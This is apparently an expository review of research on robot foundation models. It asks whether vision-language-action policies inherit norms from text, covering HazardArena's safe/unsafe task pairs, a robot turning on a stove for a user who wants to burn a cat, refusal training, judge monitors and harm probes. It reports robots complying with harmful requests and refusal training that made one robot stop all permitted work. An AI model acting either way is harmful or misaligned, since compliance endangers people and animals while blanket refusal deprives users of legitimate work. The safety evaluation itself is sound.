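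With short vectors and patchy data, forward-backward models tend to collapse to a few policies that are of little use. Tirinzoni and colleagues gave Motivo its second objective, the push towards human motion capture, to prevent this. They took 8,902 motion-capture clips, about 29 hours in all, and gave each clip $\tau$ of $n$ states the vector

$$z_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(s_i)$$

which amounts to a reward for being in the states that the clip shows. A second network, the discriminator, receives a state and a vector, and learns to tell the human clips from Motivo's own movements. During training, each policy then maximises

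$$F(s,a,z)^{\top}z + \alpha\,Q_D(s,a,z)$$

where $Q_D$ is the expected future reward for passing as human and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Where the task reward leaves a tie, as it did on the stairs, the second term can decide.

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested Motivo on 45 rewards, such as moving in a given direction or raising the arms to a given height. For comparison, they trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, TD3, from scratch on each one. On average, Motivo earned 61% of TD3's return. Fifty people who watched videos of both judged that they solved the tasks about equally often, but found Motivo more human-like in 83% of comparisons and TD3 in only 4%. Tirinzoni and colleagues suggest that the rewards were underspecified and that the pull towards the training clips filled the gaps with "human-like biases". For example, a reward for moving forward may not specify what the arms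 should do, so TD3 can earn it with any arm movement that keeps the body going.

These ratings are good evidence that data about people can supply traits that a reward leaves out. They are weaker evidence of selection, because pretraining pulled every policy toward human-like behavior, so choosing a particular $z$ doesn't add it. Persona selection would require the extra traits to vary with $z$ and to occur together as they do in people.

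Because the discriminator receives the vector as well as the state, it can pull each policy towards the clips whose vectors resemble its own. If the people who walked fastest in the recordings also tended to look straight ahead, a vector for speed might bring that habit along. Tirinzoni and colleagues compared this discriminator with one that received only the state. The version with the vector was better at copying motions, but the two did about equally well on reward tasks. They scored those tasks by return, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the manner of moving differed.

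Motivo could express only a small part of a character. It senses only its own body, and Tirinzoni and colleagues had removed motions that involved objects. It could move hastily or stiffly, but it couldn't treat another person badly because it can't perceive one. The model also does worse on tasks far from the recordings, reaching 87% of TD3's return on locomotion but only 16% on a handstand.

### Training that changes only the vector

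With a few extra runs, a developer can search for a better vector than the formula gives. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, did this for four models, including Motivo, on 64 tasks. They froze the policy network and adjusted only $z$, so this post-training could only select among policies the network already contained.

The vector from the formula can be a poor choice because $B$ captures only part of the reward. Sikchi and colleagues split the value of an action accordingly:

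$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^{\top}z_r + Q^{\pi_z}_{\text{rest}}(s,a)$$

where the second term is the value of whatever part of the reward $B$ can't express. One of their methods, ReLA, trains a small network to estimate that term and moves $z$ in the direction that raises the total. The other, LoLA, tries several vectors close to the current one from the same starting state. It then moves towards those that earned more than the others. This requires putting the body back into an earlier state exactly, which is easy in simulation but seldom possible with a real robot.

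After only 20 episodes of training, LoLA had improved on the original vector's performance by about 10% on simpler simulated bodies and about 40% on Motivo's humanoid, so the policy family contained better behaviour than the formula's vector produced.

Sikchi and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of the policy network, starting from the same policies. On the humanoid, every version of this fine-tuning destroyed the existing skill within a few steps and failed to recover it quickly. Marks and colleagues conjectured that deep learning tends to reuse mechanisms a network already has, but here ordinary training missed good policies that could be reached by changing a few hundred numbers. This is a harsh test of the conjecture, because reinforcement learning on a few episodes gives a much noisier signal than fine-tuning a language model on written answers. Sikchi and colleagues attribute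 the failure to the size of the networks and the humanoid's many inputs and joints, and suggest that penalizing changes to the policy might help.

On the simpler bodies, ReLA and LoLA reached similar returns after 300 episodes but ended at different vectors, so the return on one task does not determine which policy the search finds. Two vectors that score equally well may lead to different behaviour in states that never arise in the task, just as the three hasty table-clearing robots would have matched the same demonstrations. Sikchi and colleagues measured how far apart the vectors were, but not how differently the policies would act in those states.

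### Repertoires and intents

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) searches the space of vectors for a repertoire of many different policies, whereas most users extract one policy for each task. The method divides possible behaviour into a grid of 2,500 cells, for instance by how a walking robot's feet touch the ground, and looks for the best policy in each cell. Even before the search, 10,000 random vectors filled more of the grid than 10,000 random policy networks did. An untrained model of the same design did much worse, so the variety came from pretraining. Vectors halfway between two others tended to produce intermediate behaviour, whereas averaging the weights of two ordinary networks brought no consistent benefit.

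A repertoire of thousands of distinct behaviours is no evidence that a model has learned distinct agents, because much of the training data came from programs that explored at random, with no people or purposeful agents to imitate. Bendib and colleagues found that data of this kind consistently gave better repertoires than recordings of experts, because the experts covered less of what the body could do. They also note that searching longer can't find behaviour outside the pretrained space, so selecting a vector can't create a disposition that pretraining left out.

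The models also acquired a varied repertoire well before they could reliably find the right policy for a task. In two of the harder environments, the quality of the repertoire levelled off soon after the first 40,000 training steps, while the policies that the formula picked for a stated reward kept improving long afterwards.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P-BFM*, call the space of vectors an "intent space". Their model controls a Unitree G1 humanoid that senses the ground with a depth camera. An intent is any input that Motivo also accepts, such as a reward for raising an arm. The backward network receives the body's state but no terrain information, so the same reward gives the same vector on a flat floor and on steps. The policy does receive terrain information, and it changes the robot's stride, posture and footholds to carry out the same intent on different ground.

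This has one feature of intent in the stricter sense, because a fixed aim leads to different movements as circumstances change. But the user supplies the aim each time, and it can be very narrow. With the vector alone, the robot sometimes reproduced the pattern of a walk while stepping in place in front of an obstacle. It progressed reliably only after Wang, Li and colleagues added separate instructions for heading and speed.

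P-BFM could also produce broad behaviour without a short vector or human data. Its designers deliberately left out the input that would let the backward network distinguish a flat floor from a staircase, so that one instruction would work everywhere. A developer who rewarded hasty movement on a flat floor would therefore get the same vector as for a staircase. The robot might then hurry on the stairs, unless the policy had learned that the terrain required slower steps.

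None of these studies directly measured this possibility or the spread in the two-number example. Wang, Li and colleagues scored errors in joint angles, speed and heading, along with foot sliding and recovery from pushes. Sikchi and colleagues scored returns, and Bendib and colleagues scored the range and quality of the behaviours they found. The human-likeness ratings for Motivo come closest, because they concern something the rewards did not specify. But they compare Motivo with TD3, and measuring spread would require comparing Motivo's own vectors with one another in situations not used to choose them.

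## Whether norms learned from text reach a robot's actions

Unlike a simulated body that learned to move from motion capture, a vision-language-action model (VLA) has a language component trained on text about all kinds of people, including many who would never hand a knife to a baby. Post-training can select such a persona in a robot only if what the model learned from text can affect the robot's actions. One way to check this is to give the robot a task that it is able to do but that would hurt someone. If norms learned from text affect its actions, it should decline the task or at least carry it out differently.

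### From web text to motion

The current approach dates back to RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. Li and colleagues describe how RT-2 treated robot actions as tokens and trained on web data and robot demonstrations together. In this design, developers divide each control signal, such as how far to turn the wrist, into a fixed set of bins and give each bin a token. The model has to produce the tokens one at a time, which can be too slow for a robot that must adjust its grip many times a second.

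$\pi_{0.5}$, which the company Physical Intelligence presented in 2025, is closer to present practice. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, trace its development from Gemma 2B, a language model. Further training on images and text produced PaliGemma-3B, which behaviour cloning on robot demonstrations then turned into a policy. $\pi_{0.5}$ produces motion by flow matching, which transforms random numbers in a few steps into a stretch of continuous movement, guided by the language part's internal activity. Its developers also included web data in the robot training, which might be expected to protect what the model already knew.

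A robot could inherit knowledge of objects from training on web data, which would let it recognise a kind of mug that appeared in none of its demonstrations. It could also inherit the ability to understand instructions, such as telling a request to open a drawer from a request to push a plate, and norms that would lead it to refuse some requests.

There is fair evidence that robots have the knowledge and the understanding. Li and colleagues say that VLAs can adapt to new objects and have rudimentary common sense about physical interactions. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, started two versions of NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.7 from the same scenes and changed only the instruction. The two versions completed the instructed task in 92% and 96% of runs. The robot training also included those instructions, so the result can't show how much of the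 understanding came from web text. In other set-ups, instructions influence the motion much less.

Behaviour cloning tends to preserve a policy's ability to recognise a mug or understand a request, because both help it predict the demonstrator's next movement. Cloning doesn't support norms in this way, because a norm against hurting people doesn't improve these predictions when every demonstration shows a harmless task. Jang and colleagues point out that the data also contain no case in which the robot should hold still. Each recording starts with an instruction and ends when the task is done, and some developers delete the steps in which the robot doesn't move.

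### Safe and unsafe versions of one movement

When a robot fails to push a fork into a power strip, it may have refused or it may have missed. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates the two. It pairs every unsafe task with safe versions that have the same scene, starting layout and type of movement, and differ only in the object or its destination. For example, the robot might put a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stovetop in the unsafe one. A robot that can do the safe task should be physically able to do the unsafe one too.

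The benchmark has 51 scenarios covering seven kinds of hazard, including fire, chemicals, privacy and loss of property. For their main tests, Chen and colleagues chose ten pairs, each made up of a safe and an unsafe version of a task. They fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations, all of safe tasks, then ran each model about 150 times on each version. A robot can nearly complete a dangerous act and then drop the object, so they also recorded whether the gripper or the object reached a critical point, such as the space just above the mouth of a glass. The table shows averages over the ten pairs.

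| Model | Completed, safe | Completed, unsafe | Reached critical point, safe | Reached critical point, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 14% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 53% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 68% | 50% |
| $\pi_0$ | 36% | 33% | 66% | 61% |

All four models were a little less likely to complete the unsafe tasks than the safe versions. A weak norm could produce this gap, but so could unfamiliarity, because the models had trained on the safe versions but not the unsafe ones. Testing them on harmless tasks they had not trained on would show how large a drop to expect from unfamiliarity alone.

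The differences between tasks also make a norm an unlikely explanation. Text about people contains far stronger warnings about babies than about eggs, yet $\pi_0$ completed the unsafe version of handing something to a baby in 67% of runs, against 71% for the safe version. Its biggest relative drop was on putting an egg in a microwave, from 18% of safe runs to 7% of unsafe runs. On that task, NORA reached the critical point in 48% of safe runs and 8% of unsafe runs.

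Chen and colleagues also compared early and final checkpoints, and found that success on the unsafe tasks rose along with success on the safe ones. They call this hazard amplification, but the simpler description is that the robots became more skilled and nothing restrained the new skill. This is a broad spread of skill with no sign of a change in character, although the name may suggest that harmless demonstrations taught the robots something harmful.

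The pattern also held outside simulation. Chen and colleagues tested $\pi_0$ on a real Franka arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby and an unplugged power strip, and ran 100 trials for each instruction. The model completed 46.0% of the safe tasks on average and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. With the mannequin, it completed 89% of the safe tasks and 82% of the unsafe ones.

HazardArena changes an object or a destination along with the danger. Karne and Balaji kept the physical task the same and changed only the reason the user gave for it. In one example, the robot has to turn on a stove. In the harmless version, the user explains that someone is about to cook. In the most blunt harmful version, the user wants to burn the paws of a cat that jumps onto it. In two intermediate versions, the user implies the harm or states it as a fact. Even when the harm was only implied, human annotators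 recognised a harmful intention in 82% of the versions.

$\pi_{0.5}$ completed the task in 97.1% of runs when given a harmless reason. When given harmful reasons, it completed the task in 95.4%, 96.6% and 95.4% of runs, from the least to the most blunt. Each figure comes from 175 runs in one simulated kitchen. A helpful person who had absorbed ordinary norms would presumably have balked at least at the blunt requests, but the robot showed no sign of reluctance.

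OpenVLA-OFT, the other model tested, succeeded in 19 of 20 runs when the user gave no reason for the task, but it never completed a task when the user gave a reason, whether harmful or harmless. Its training paired each task with a single fixed instruction, and adding a full sentence was enough to make it fail. Without the harmless reasons as a control, an experimenter could have mistaken this failure for a refusal to help with harm.

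### Teaching a robot to hold back

Chen and colleagues tested two ways to add norms that are missing from a robot's behaviour. One leaves the robot's policy unchanged and adds a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as a judge that looks at the scene and the instruction and can replace the robot's action with a command to hold still. On average over the seven kinds of hazard, the judge caught 77% of unsafe cases and wrongly stopped 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards, such as throwing away valuables. Because the judge supplies the norms, the policy itself has no more of them than before.

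The other remedy is further training. For every safe demonstration, Chen and colleagues added an automatically generated refusal, in which the arm approaches the objects but returns to its starting pose before the critical point. They report average results for two of the models.

| Model and training | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed | Unsafe, reached critical point |
|---|---|---|---|
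| VLA-Adapter, safe only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter, with refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| $\pi_0$, safe only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| $\pi_0$, with refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |

On the real arm, training on refusals cut unsafe completions from 39.6% to 0.4% while barely affecting safe work. But the training refusals came from the same twin scenarios as the tests, so the robots may have learned a list of things not to do. A robot that had become cautious would also refuse hazards that weren't in its refusal training.

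The failures that remained in simulation suggest that the robots learned a list of hazards. They largely avoided easily recognised ones, such as the power socket, and failed most often where the safe and unsafe versions of a task look and sound most alike, as when the robot hands something to a baby. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training works by matching surface patterns. Their real-robot result fits this conclusion less well, because the rate for the mannequin task fell from 82% to 0%.

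Jang and colleagues tested more directly how far learned restraint generalizes. They first gave six models from five families an empty instruction. All six started moving in every one of 200 runs, and five went on to complete some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of those runs. Adding "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction did not make any of them hold still.

Jang and colleagues then fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 for 5,000 steps on 200 demonstrations. In 15% of the training samples (about 24,000), they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and set the correct action to no movement. They trained three copies this way with different random seeds, and an otherwise identical model without the replaced samples.

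The training worked on the kinds of input it covered. When the instruction was an empty string, "do something" or "xxx", the three copies completed no task in 1,800 runs, while the comparison model completed a task in 60.5% to 63.0% of its runs. The training also worked on neutral sentences that it had not included. The arms seldom touched anything, although in two of the copies they often drifted by more than five centimetres.

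When asked for objects that were not in the scene, however, the three copies never held still. They completed some other task in 66% to 70% of runs, against 63.5% for the comparison model. A person who had learned to wait when there is nothing sensible to do would also have waited here. The training had taught the copies to recognize instructions whose wording doesn't describe a task, but a request for a missing object is worded like an ordinary task.

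In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to hold still when given a single prohibited task, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. They took recordings of that task and replaced every action with a command to keep the arm still and the gripper as it was. They also kept training the policy on the original actions from the other tasks. Each update used eight samples of holding still and eight of ordinary work, and training for a prohibited task took 300 updates and about twelve minutes of computing.

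After this brief training, OpenVLA-OFT no longer completed the prohibited tasks from a normal start. Liu and colleagues also let the original policy begin a task and then handed control to the retrained one, sometimes when the robot was already holding the bottle. The original policy would have finished 99.7% of these tasks. The retrained one finished 1.3%, with no recorded drops or falls. Success on permitted tasks stayed between 93.1% and 96.9%. On the tasks where they tested it, the retrained policy also stopped when they paraphrased the instructions or changed the colour of the images.

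How far stopping spread depended on the training examples. When Liu and colleagues left ordinary work out of the training, the robot's success rate fell to zero on every group of permitted tasks they tested, presumably because it held still there too. When they kept the ordinary work but taught stopping only on the part of the recording before the gripper closed, the robot stopped from a normal start but finished almost every prohibited task it took over midway (100.0% in one group of tasks and 98.7% in another). Spreading the same number of stopping examples over the whole recording reduced both figures to 0.6%.

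The lesson therefore spread either to everything the robot did or barely at all, depending on what else it was trained on. Neither outcome is what we would expect if training had selected a careful agent. A careful agent would keep putting the ketchup in the basket, and if it understood that the bottle must not go on the rack, it would not forget this when it picked the bottle up. Zhao and colleagues had to add a penalty to keep behaviours from spreading in language models, and here ordinary demonstrations of other tasks had a similar effect.

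Liu and colleagues did not test whether a robot that had learned to stop one prohibited task would stop another it had not trained on. The result would have been hard to interpret, because the prohibited tasks were harmless household chores with no shared reason for the ban, so the robot had no general principle to learn from them. A fairer test of selection would use prohibitions that people would recognise as related, such as keeping hot, sharp and poisonous things away from children.

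### Where the norms might have gone

There are several explanations for why a robot built on so much text acts as if it had no norms. The norms may survive in the language part of the model but have no way to influence the robot's movements. Behavior cloning may have overwritten them. Or the demonstrations, which never show a refusal, may outweigh them. More than one of these explanations can be true, and they have different implications for whether a persona could govern a robot.

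Karne and Balaji trained linear probes to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones using a model's internal activity. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Probes on Gemma and PaliGemma were almost perfect. Probes on $\pi_{0.5}$ scored lower than those on PaliGemma by 0.20 for implied harm and 0.17 for harm stated as fact, but by only 0.03 for blunt harm. Probes on OpenVLA-OFT scored lower than those on Prismatic, the vision-language model it builds on, by 0.27, 0.20 and 0.14 respectively.

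These losses suggest that robot training overwrote something, even though web data remained in $\pi_{0.5}$'s training. But overwriting may not fully explain how $\pi_{0.5}$ handled the blunt requests. The probe still scored them above harmless instructions in nearly every comparison, yet the robot completed 95.4% of the tasks, so some information about harm was present but did not change the behaviour. But with a threshold set to avoid flagging harmless instructions, the probe caught only 16% of the blunt requests, though Karne and Balaji caution that such thresholds were noisy.

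The probes don't show much more than this. A classifier that only counted words did almost as well as the probes of the original models, so the probes may have detected vocabulary more than an understanding of harm. The information may also have changed into a form that a linear probe can't detect. Both robots had been fine-tuned on the same small benchmark, and Karne and Balaji could not separate the effect of that fine-tuning from that of robot training in general.

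Recognising harm is only part of having a norm. Predicting a novelist's account of a poisoning requires a model to represent the harm accurately, but does not train it to object. To show that robot training removed a norm, an experimenter would first need to show that PaliGemma had one, for instance by asking it in words whether to carry out the same requests. Chen and colleagues argue that safety knowledge probably exists in the pretrained models, because Qwen3-VL-32B recognised many hazards when used as a judge. That model was separate from the policies under test, so its success is weak evidence about what the policies had inherited.

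Some internal concepts clearly can affect the arm. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, found a direction $u_i$ in a VLA's internal activity for each of many concepts, such as a bowl or gasoline. They express the current activity as a combination of these directions with coefficients $z_i$, and compute a risk score

$$s = \sum_i w_i\,|z_i|$$

When $s$ passes a threshold, the method shrinks the coefficients of the riskiest concepts. The paper reports that this cut the success rate of harmful requests by over 70% on its benchmarks. The knowledge of gasoline came from inside the model and could affect its output, but the harmfulness weights $w_i$ came from a separate language model. The result is therefore better evidence that the model inherited knowledge of objects than that it inherited norms.

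Persona selection does not directly imply that demonstrations outweigh norms, although the two ideas sound similar. Suppose a model starts with 90% of its weight on people who refuse harmful requests and 10% on people who will do anything. Both kinds of people would put a bowl on a plate, so recordings of such tasks are no evidence about which kind is acting. After training on 1,000 of these recordings, the robot should still refuse 90% of harmful requests.

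The answer changes if scrupulous people are slightly overcautious and refuse one harmless request in a hundred. The chance that such a person completes 1,000 harmless tasks in a row is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. If the model treats all the recordings as the work of one person, the weight on scrupulous people falls from 90% to about 0.04%. Recordings without refusals can thus greatly reduce the weight on people who sometimes refuse, even when the recordings show no wrongdoing.

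If training only lowered the weight on refusers, a handful of recorded refusals should restore it, and the robot should then refuse harmful requests of every kind, including kinds absent from those recordings. If cloning overwrote the norms, refusals should stay close to the hazards in the training, as they seem to have done in HazardArena's simulations. This test is worse at distinguishing outweighed norms from a missing path between the model's recognition of hazards and its actions, because training that built a path for one hazard might also let the model act on its recognition of others.

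To help tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could strengthen the direction inside the model that separates harmful from harmless instructions while the robot works. If the arm carries on exactly as before, a missing path from that direction to the robot's actions is the better explanation. If the arm slows or turns back without any training on refusals, a path exists and the demonstrations had outweighed its influence. To test for overwriting, the experimenter could repeat the robot training with the language part frozen, then check whether the probes keep their accuracy and whether refusals generalize further.

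HazardArena already has most of what is needed to test whether trained refusals spread to new kinds of hazard. A developer could train a robot to refuse tasks involving six of HazardArena's seven kinds of hazard, then test it on the seventh. The test should also include harmless tasks the robot has not practised, to check that it has not merely become reluctant to move.

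## When text has little influence on the robot's behaviour

A persona learned from text can govern a robot only if text affects how the robot moves. This influence can be weak for three reasons. First, the policy may have learned from little text. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that early robot transformers trained from scratch on robot recordings, most of which pair many images and movements with a single instruction. Second, a policy built on a language model may have lost much of that model's knowledge during robot training. Third, the policy may have kept that knowledge, but its action expert, the part that produces the motion, may make little use of it.

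All three kinds of robot might carry out a harmful request without hesitation, but post-training should affect them differently. If the policy learned from little text, there is no character from text for post-training to select. If robot training erased what the policy had learned from text, the policy would have to learn it again, which takes more than shifting weight between existing personas. But if that knowledge is intact and unused, training the action expert to respond to language could let a persona learned from text influence the arm, whether that persona is considerate or malicious.

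### How a policy learns to ignore its instruction

If a camera shows a gripper closing on a drawer handle, the instruction was almost certainly to open or close the drawer. Xu and colleagues use information theory to show why this matters. Let $a$ be the action, $v$ the camera images and $\ell$ the instruction, and let $H$ stand for entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty. Then

$$H(a\mid v) - H(a\mid v,\ell) \;=\; H(\ell\mid v) - H(\ell\mid v,a) \;\le\; H(\ell\mid v)$$

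Once the policy has the images $v$, the instruction $\ell$ can reduce the training loss by at most $H(\ell\mid v)$, the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after looking at the images. When the images nearly determine the instruction, this uncertainty is small, so a policy that ignores language does almost as well in training as one that uses it.

Suppose ten equally common tasks take place in one kitchen, and the arm's position reveals the task after the first 5% of each recording. The uncertainty is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ in the opening frames and zero afterwards, so it averages about 0.12. Ignoring the instruction would therefore raise the loss by at most 0.12 per step, even though the robot would start the wrong task nine times out of ten. If each task had its own kitchen, ignoring the instruction would not raise the loss.

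The inequality shows that a model loses little by taking the shortcut, but not that it will learn to take it. To argue that it will, Xu and colleagues also claim that training favours the simpler solution when the action expert starts from random weights. Experiments support their conclusion at least where the scene makes the task obvious. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx", and when the experimenters removed the bottle, it reached for the place where the bottle usually stood.

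Policies use the instruction when nothing else indicates the task. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and the ten tasks in one part of it, LIBERO-Goal, are all set in the same kitchen. Jang and colleagues cite an experiment there by Xie and Alanwar, in which OpenVLA-OFT switched to another task in 97% of runs when the instruction changed. They also cite a test by Jiang and colleagues on another part, LIBERO-Object, in which four policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials when the instruction named a different one. One of the four, GR00T N1.7, had followed changed instructions well in Jang and colleagues' own experiments on LIBERO-Goal. The difference is probably because most parts of LIBERO pair each layout with only one task.

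Even on LIBERO-Goal, the instruction seems mainly to select a task from a list. Jang and colleagues built a safeguard that compares the robot's first planned movement with the one it would plan for an empty instruction, and holds the arm still if the two are nearly equal. In five of six policies, the safeguard worked on inputs that named no task. This means that such inputs barely change the first movement in those policies, and the scene determines what the robot does. Once a policy has identified the task, the rest of the instruction may also hardly matter, which could explain why $\pi_{0.5}$ turned on the stove as readily for a user who wanted to hurt a cat as for one who wanted to cook.

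### Learning to move before learning to follow instructions

Xu and colleagues try to prevent the shortcut by training the action expert on images alone before they introduce any instructions. They use Bayes' rule to split the policy into two factors:

$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell)\;\propto\;\pi^{p}(a\mid v)\;\mathcal{L}(\ell\mid v,a)$$

The prior $\pi^{p}$ gives the movements that are plausible in a scene, whatever the instruction. The likelihood $\mathcal{L}$ measures how well an instruction fits a movement in that scene. If the robot is in front of a drawer and a cup, the prior might favour reaching for either. The instruction "open the drawer" would then make reaching for the cup very unlikely.

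Training has two stages of 100,000 steps each:

1. The action expert learns the prior from half of the data, without instructions. It has ten attention layers at this point, and the vision-language model that supplies its image features stays frozen.
2. Xu and colleagues insert ten new layers between the old ones, let the instructions in and train the whole policy on all the data. A learned gate at each layer controls how much of the vision-language model's activity enters the action expert.

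The network never computes $\mathcal{L}$ separately. It is meant to learn $\mathcal{L}$ implicitly in the second stage, as the policy learns to adjust its movements to the instruction.

An untrained action expert can improve quickly by learning from the images. Once it has done so, it has little left to gain except from the instruction. That seems reason enough for the order of training to matter, even though, by Xu and colleagues' own inequality, the instruction can't reduce the loss more in the second stage than it could have from the start.

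In the *LIBERO-PRO* tests where the instruction names a different object from the same scene, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed at most 1% of tasks in each of the benchmark's four parts, while the two-stage policy completed between 12% and 62%. Xu and colleagues also ran a simulated pick-and-place test to find out where the gain came from. The table gives success rates for four versions of their model. In two of them, they kept the action expert's training signal from changing the vision-language model.

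| Training | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, signal allowed | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| One stage, signal blocked | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Two stages, signal blocked | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Two stages, signal allowed | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

These results help to distinguish knowledge lost during robot training from knowledge the robot fails to use. Protecting the vision-language model, without any other change, raised success with new objects by two percentage points and lowered it with new containers by 26. Protection should have helped much more if robot training failed mainly because it damaged that model. Adding the first stage while keeping the protection then raised success with new objects from 58% to 74%. The vision-language model was equally protected in both cases, so the improvement presumably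 came from better use of knowledge it already had.

This doesn't rule out the losses that Karne and Balaji found, because their probes concerned harmful requests, not the names of objects. Success rates are also only an indirect measure of what remains in the language part.

After fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations per task, the two-stage policy succeeded in 29 of 30 trials on a real arm with familiar objects, and $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 27. With new objects, containers and surroundings, the two-stage policy succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 16. When a single instruction described two tasks in sequence, $\pi_{0.5}$ typically tried to put every object in the storage box and never moved on to the second task. The two models also differ in their pretraining data and design, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the table that the two stages help.

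The split also suggests why refusals are hard to obtain. In this formula, language can only reweight movements that are already plausible under the prior. Suppose the prior gives holding still a probability of 0.001 because the demonstrations almost never show it. The instruction would have to fit holding still about 1,000 times better than it fits moving for the robot to be as likely to wait as to act. Even a fully intact considerate persona in the language part might not have that much influence.

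### Learning from instructions without images

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, take the opposite approach and remove the images. They first tested how strongly an ordinary policy connects words with movement. They trained a small VLA on short movements, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left, then kept the instruction fixed and changed the image. The arm moved in the instructed direction in 98 of 100 cases with the matching image, 63 with no image, and 35 with an image from a recording of the opposite movement.

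The result without an image is hard to interpret because the policy had always received images in training and might respond erratically without them. The conflicting images were ordinary ones from the same kind of recording, and when the policy received them, the arm moved against the instruction more often than it followed it. The policy had therefore learned to infer the direction from the image even when the instruction stated it.

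Lin and colleagues then cut 9,560 robot recordings into short segments. A vision-language model described each movement without mentioning the scene, and human annotators discarded the poor descriptions, which left 33,116 segments. In the new pretraining stage, the policy had to predict the movement from only the description and the robot's joint state. For comparison, they pretrained an identical policy on the same segments with the images restored. They then fine-tuned all the policies in the same way, with images.

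| Pretraining | MetaWorld (simulated) | LIBERO (simulated) | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 92.9% | 38.3% |
| With images | 79.8% | 94.4% | 48.3% |
| Without images | 83.0% | 95.3% | 81.7% |
| Both kinds mixed | 87.5% | 95.8% | 83.3% |

Removing the images helped most on the real arm, as the shortcut explanation predicts. The robot had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf or put a drink in one of nine squares. Within each task, the starting scene was the same for every target, so the robot could identify the target only from the instruction. Each policy had only 60 trials, but the increase from 29 to 49 successes is probably too large to be due to chance.

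Lin and colleagues also report that the policy kept following the instructed direction when they gave it a conflicting joint state. The policy received no images in that test, so the result can't show whether a conflicting image would still override the instruction after fine-tuning.

*Qwen-VLA* (2026), from the Qwen team, uses a similar first stage on a much larger scale. The team freezes the vision-language model and trains the action expert to produce whole movements from an instruction and a description of the robot. A motion-planning program generated most of the training data, about 7.2 million movements for six types of arm, from six templates such as pushing an object or swapping two objects. The team also used recordings of human teleoperators with the images removed.

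The team compared mixtures of generated and human movements by giving each resulting model the same later training and testing it on a simulated arm. Without the text-only stage, the model succeeded in 60.9% of attempts. With the stage, success rose to 64.1% using only generated movements and to 71.1% using about 20% generated and 80% human movements, but fell to 51.0% using only human movements. The team explains that human recordings keep the movements physically realistic but cover fewer tasks, so the action expert learns too narrow a connection between words and motion. In one version of the test, leaving the images in during the text-only stage lowered success by 2.9 percentage points.

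Xu and colleagues first train without instructions, while the other two teams first train without images. All three report improvements over training on everything from the start, but they used different models and tests, so their results can't show which order is better. Part of the benefit may come from starting the full training with an action expert that has already learned to produce movements. Lin and colleagues' comparison suggests that withholding the images also helps, since pretraining on the same segments with images gave a smaller improvement.

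None of this training would teach a robot to respond to character, because instructions such as "lower the object downward toward the target" describe a movement, not who is moving the object or why. A robot that learns from them should follow directions more reliably, but they give it no new basis for moving differently for a cruel user than for a kind one.

### Which words change the motion

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined the internals of $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 to find which wording changes affect the robot's motion. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO tasks and altered the instruction in one of five ways: replacing a word with a synonym, replacing it with a more general term, reversing a direction such as left, naming an object that was not in the scene, or deleting the whole instruction.

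Their main technique, activation patching, runs the model on the altered instruction but replaces the internal activity at one layer $j$ with the activity that the original instruction produced there. The effect of that layer is

$$\text{effect}(j) = M\big(h_j \leftarrow h_j^{\text{original}}\big) - M\big(h_j^{\text{altered}}\big)$$

where $h_j$ is the activity at layer $j$ and $M$ is the error in the predicted motion, measured against the human demonstration. A large effect means that the layer carries information from the instruction that matters for the motion. Because testing every layer this way is slow, Wulff and Cangelosi used a faster approximation throughout and checked it against the exact method on some layers. For GR00T, the two agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95. For $\pi_{0.5}$ the correlation was only 0.09, so the approximation can't show which of that model's layers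 respond to language.

In GR00T, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects. Naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which suggests that the model was hardly sensitive to whether the object was present. Language had most of its influence in roughly the first ten of the action expert's 32 layers, and this influence rose and fell in step with the layers through which information from the vision-language model enters. In $\pi_{0.5}$, Wulff and Cangelosi separately compared internal activity and found visible changes only when they reversed a direction or deleted the instruction. The exact method suggested that the early layers of $\pi_{0.5}$ respond most, but its results differed most from those of the approximation on reversed directions.

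The small effect of absent objects fits what Jang and colleagues saw in complete runs. When they asked for impossible actions with objects that were present, two versions of GR00T completed some other task in 61% to 73% of runs. A policy that uses the words only to choose among familiar movements would behave this way.

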